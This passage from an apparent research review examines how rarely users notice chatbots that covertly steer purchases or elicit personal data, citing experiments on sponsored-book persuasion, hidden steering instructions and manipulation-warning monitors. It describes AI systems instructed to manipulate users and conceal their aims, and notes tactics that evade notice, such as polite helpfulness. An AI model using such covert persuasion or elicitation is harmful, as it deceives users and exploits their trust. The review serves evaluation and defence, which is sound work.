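On the same assumptions, a user who saw both conversations side by side would pick out the extracting one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Most of the 40% therefore reflects general suspicion that an honest chatbot would also have aroused.

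The measure also shows whether a warning has made people more perceptive or merely more suspicious. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Users | Flag the extracting chatbot | Flag the honest chatbot | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Warning that makes people suspicious | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Warning that helps people discriminate | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trusting users who flag little | 15% | 2% | 1.02 |

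In a study without an honest chatbot, the two warnings would score equally, even though the first only made people distrust honest services. The trusting users would also score worst at detection, although they are the best at telling the two chatbots apart.

If 40% of users notice the elicitation with one chatbot and 30% notice it with another, an evaluator would need about 350 users for each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small studies therefore can't reliably detect differences of this size.

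### Shoppers steered towards a product

The largest experiment on what users notice is about advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which the software had secretly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then asked participants whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

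| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that only listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who reported no bias scored zero for accuracy, so the last column reflects both failure to notice bias, which was the main problem, and mistakes about which books were promoted. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who used the chatbot told to hide its aim. People who did notice were usually right about which books it had promoted, with an average accuracy of 80.1% and 68.0% respectively.

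The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. Dividing the overall accuracy by the accuracy of those who reported bias implies that about 10% of users reported it for the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Using that as the false-alarm rate gives a $d'$ of about 0.5 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the concealed one, close to the invented example. These values are approximate because the comparison chatbot was not fully neutral and the researchers tested the concealed one a few weeks later. Still, they suggest that instructing the chatbot to be discreet greatly reduced users' already limited ability to detect its bias. The instruction also made the chatbot less persuasive, so an operator who wants to avoid notice may have to accept weaker results.

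The labelled condition shows how the wording of a question can affect the result. In nearly two thirds of answers, participants failed to identify promoted books that carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants may also have answered no to the first question because they did not consider a chatbot *biased* if it openly labelled its sponsors. An evaluator who asked users whether a chatbot had "manipulated" them could have the same problem.

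After the debriefing, participants could again choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. In the three persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. About a third had originally kept it, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. Like the objection test, this second choice shows how people react once they know what the chatbot was doing, although a dollar is a poor measure of how much someone minds.

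Participants noticed far more often in an earlier experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. The assistant secretly favoured one of them, and about 61% of participants said it had tried to influence their choice.

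Several features of the design would have raised that figure. The instructions said that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Participants answered a yes-or-no question and could earn a bonus for a correct answer. Every version of the assistant steered participants, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate.

But the researchers also asked those who said yes which book the assistant favoured, and 96.3% named the right one. Guessers would have been right half the time, which implies that only about 7% were guessing. The rest had real evidence for their answer, but they may have found it only when the question made them look back over the conversation, in which the assistant mentioned the favoured book about 1.7 times as often as the other. The two shopping experiments together suggest that many people can recognise steering when told to look for it,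 but few do so unprompted.

### Manipulation that looks like help

Shi and colleagues' interviews help explain why people miss manipulative replies. Their participants, all aged 18 to 29, read 11 scenarios based mostly on reported incidents. For each scenario, the interviewer asked which of two replies, if either, felt manipulative. On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 manipulative replies, or 68%.

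The paper also gives a total of 310 out of 374 (82.9%), which can't be the same measure. This higher figure may include people who recognised the tactic only after the interviewer defined it for them. Both figures are probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use, where users don't see the neutral reply for comparison and aren't asked about manipulation.

Participants readily recognised manipulation that broke a strong norm, such as a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor, or that had an obvious commercial aim. Only half recognised excessive flattery. Those who missed manipulation tended to see it as ordinary politeness or thoroughness, focus on whether the reply answered their question, or assume that the AI knew better than they did. These tendencies would help an AI study adviser elicit personal information unnoticed, because its questions are polite and come with useful advice,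 and a student worried about an exam is focused on the advice.

In one scenario close to elicitation, the chatbot suddenly asks an uninvited personal question. Some participants called this snooping, and one recalled a chatbot that had unexpectedly asked about their boss during a conversation about careers. Another said the question crossed a line and made them uncomfortable, but did not call it manipulative. An evaluator who counted only the word "manipulative" would have recorded that person as noticing nothing.

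The question in this scenario was also abrupt, and the surprise alerted people. The study adviser's excuses remove that surprise. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found in interviews that empathy aroused suspicion when it seemed to replace practical help. A chatbot that solves the user's problem first would also avoid this cause of suspicion.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

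*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can help people during a conversation. The system, built at the MIT Media Lab, reads each message from a chatbot and shows a cartoon dog beside the chat. When it detects manipulation, the dog barks and a message prompts the user to think again.

The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then research a work presentation. The researchers scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 messages to each contain one of five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user had not raised, and harmful advice. After each of these messages, participants made a choice, such as whether to accept the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

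| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning at the time | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

In the experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative messages. Neither flagging nor participants' later ratings of how much manipulation there had been differed significantly between groups. Yet people who received a simple warning at the right moment accepted significantly fewer of the steered choices than those who received no help. No other group differed significantly from the group without help. The simple warning and the warning that required a written reply did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that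 requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

People may have noticed more than they flagged. Pressing the button took effort and brought no reward, and they had little reason to report a message that a cartoon dog had just barked at. But the general ratings at the end didn't require that effort, and they showed no rise in awareness.

It is also unclear whether the warnings improved people's judgement or made them distrust the chatbot in general. The acceptance rate covers only the steered choices, so someone who turned down every suggestion would have scored as perfectly resistant. Judging by the software's average errors in the simple-warning group, nearly a third of its alerts came on messages that were not scripted to be manipulative, and human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such messages.

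The most encouraging result came from a choice between two real hotels, in which the chatbot favoured the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who received the simple warning. Avoiding it was the better decision, but people who automatically rejected whichever hotel the chatbot favoured would have avoided it too.

Of the five kinds of manipulation, the closest to covert elicitation is introducing a topic as if it followed from what the user had asked. A chatbot might use the same technique to get from exam revision to household income. Participants flagged 2% of the messages that did this and accepted 68% of the suggestions that came with them. The coders had more trouble confirming this kind of manipulation than any other, so the figures call for some caution.

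### What people think a model can work out

Users can recognise a question about their wages more easily than they can recognise that a remark about a train journey gives away their home town. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people anticipate such inferences. They showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to be able to infer each of the eight. In one text, the writer said that after he turned 30, people respected him more for driving them around, and a model inferred that he drove a taxi.

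On average, participants recognised 48% of the facts a model could infer, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, and worst on occupation, which 21% recognised. Only 8% of participants recognised the right fact in all four of their texts, and 14% missed all four.

Participants did slightly better than the comparison with random answers suggests. The paper's second score, which also gives credit for ruling out facts that a model could not infer, implies that they ruled out about 68% of those facts. They therefore called at most 32% of them inferable, compared with 48% of the facts that really were. This gives a $d'$ of at least 0.4, so participants could tell the two kinds of fact apart to some extent, but not reliably. They also knew that the study was about privacy and were looking for clues, unlike a student asking for revision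 tips.

Even after learning what the model had inferred from each text, participants who tried to rewrite it to prevent the inference succeeded only 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same information. In a sample the researchers analysed, most rewrites relied on rewording, which often left the clue in place. Making a detail vaguer or removing it worked more often. The texts were synthetic and participants weren't hiding their own secrets, so people might try harder in real life, but they would first have to realise that there was something to hide.

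### Noticing without resisting, and resisting without noticing

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the steering had a significant effect even on participants who noticed it. In the telephone-fraud experiment, many people gave information to a caller they said they had soon recognised as a machine. Almost all of the people interviewed about empathic chatbots said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, so they were aware of the effect and still disclosed information. A few limited the effect by using only text, because they thought a voice conversation made it too easy to become absorbed and let something slip.

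People who notice may have good reasons not to resist. The student might see that the study adviser is trying to learn her employer's name and decide that a good study plan is worth sharing it. That is her choice to make, but only if she knows what the company will do with the name. If she notices the attempt but doesn't know its purpose, she can't properly weigh the benefit of the plan against the risk of sharing the name.

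Users can also resist without noticing. The simple warnings in the dog experiment reduced compliance without measurably raising awareness. A fixed rule can have the same effect because users can follow it without recognizing that the chatbot is eliciting information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, a company policy kept one participant from revealing a work password.

People who are better at noticing manipulation aren't necessarily better at resisting it. In the dog experiment, participants who were better at spotting false news headlines flagged slightly more manipulation but accepted about as many steered choices as everyone else. Participants who trusted AI more accepted more steered choices and reported less manipulation. All of these correlations were weak to moderate, and the researchers measured trust after the conversations, which may have influenced it.

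An evaluation should therefore report noticing and resisting separately, and record which came first. If users stop disclosing after they flag a message, noticing may have protected them. If they flag the chatbot only after disclosing everything it was set up to elicit, a high flagging rate is little evidence of protection.

### Warnings, training and monitors

Warnings have had mixed results. Labels and a general warning did not significantly reduce the influence of Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbot. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before a conversation about public policy reduced persuasion. Smith and colleagues' DISARM interface had a larger effect in an experiment with 488 people. It labelled manipulative messages as they appeared, highlighted the relevant words and explained the hidden aim. People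 who saw these explanations shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's aim 78% less than people who didn't.

The contrast makes sense if people need to know what a particular message is meant to do, not just that the chatbot has an interest. But DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans, which an independent monitor couldn't read. Everyone in the experiment also talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so the results can't show whether people would have rejected good advice that was mislabeled.

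How a warning appears also affects whether users notice it. In interviews about an early version of DISARM, 12 participants read small labels attached to messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it, although changing its appearance slowed the decline. People also disregarded warnings more when they interrupted a task. A monitor that flags a dozen messages in one conversation, some of them innocent, may lose users' attention within a month.

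Research on misinformation offers some support for training people beforehand. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments, also cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that teaching people about manipulative techniques helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In a separate set of five studies, training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it helped them judge what was true only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

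Teaching people which facts to withhold may reduce disclosure more than teaching them which tactics to watch for. The telephone-fraud warnings, which told people what to withhold, worked better than the advice about the Scharff technique, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. Withholding those facts also would not stop an AI system from inferring them from harmless-looking clues.

Software could apply a rule of this kind by checking what the user is about to send rather than the chatbot's tactics. This should be easier to automate, since software finds disclosures much more accurately than covert attempts to obtain them. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested this approach with ten computer science students, who used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising documents and drafting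 emails. The researchers hid their interest in privacy until the end. In the first session, the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern about privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar details, and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with false ones. The students then thought more about privacy and did more to protect the information, sometimes by editing their messages themselves.

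Ten students are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the panel always came in the second session, so some of the change may have come from practice. The sensitive details were also part of the task materials. More importantly for elicitation, the researchers deliberately designed the panel to ignore health and financial information, so it would not have flagged the nursing student's wage. A tool that flagged every wage and employer would interrupt people who had good reason to mention them, unless it could also determine what the task required.

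Any monitor has to read the conversation, which creates another privacy risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a downloadable model so that a later version could run on the user's device, but in their experiment it ran on a server the researchers controlled. A monitor run by a company with its own use for the data could collect everything the chatbot collects.

### How far the evidence applies to elicitation

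Most of these experiments concern attempts to change what people buy or believe. Elicitation may be easier to notice, because the student has to type her wage herself and can read it on the screen, while a shopper never sees the instruction that favours one book. But a shopper can compare the favoured book with the others on offer. The student has no second adviser whose questions she could compare with the first one's, and she expects an adviser to ask questions, so elicitation may also be harder to notice. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger. Figures such as the 22.3% of shoppers who reported bias, or the 80% of participants who flagged nothing, are therefore not estimates of how many people would notice a study adviser collecting their incomes.

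The lessons about method carry over to elicitation better, because they depend on how people answer questions rather than on what the chatbot is designed to do. An evaluation of elicitation needs an honest chatbot for comparison just as much as an evaluation of advertising does. The gap between noticing and resisting appears with different chatbots, tasks and measures, so it would be surprising if elicitation were an exception.

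The benefit of timely warnings is the finding that needs the most caution when applied to covert elicitation. In the shopping and travel experiments, the chatbot's influence took effect only when the person made a choice, so a warning could still help after the manipulative message. A shopper who becomes suspicious at the last moment can pick another book. But a warning about the wage question has to reach the student before she answers, because the operator has her wage as soon as she sends it.
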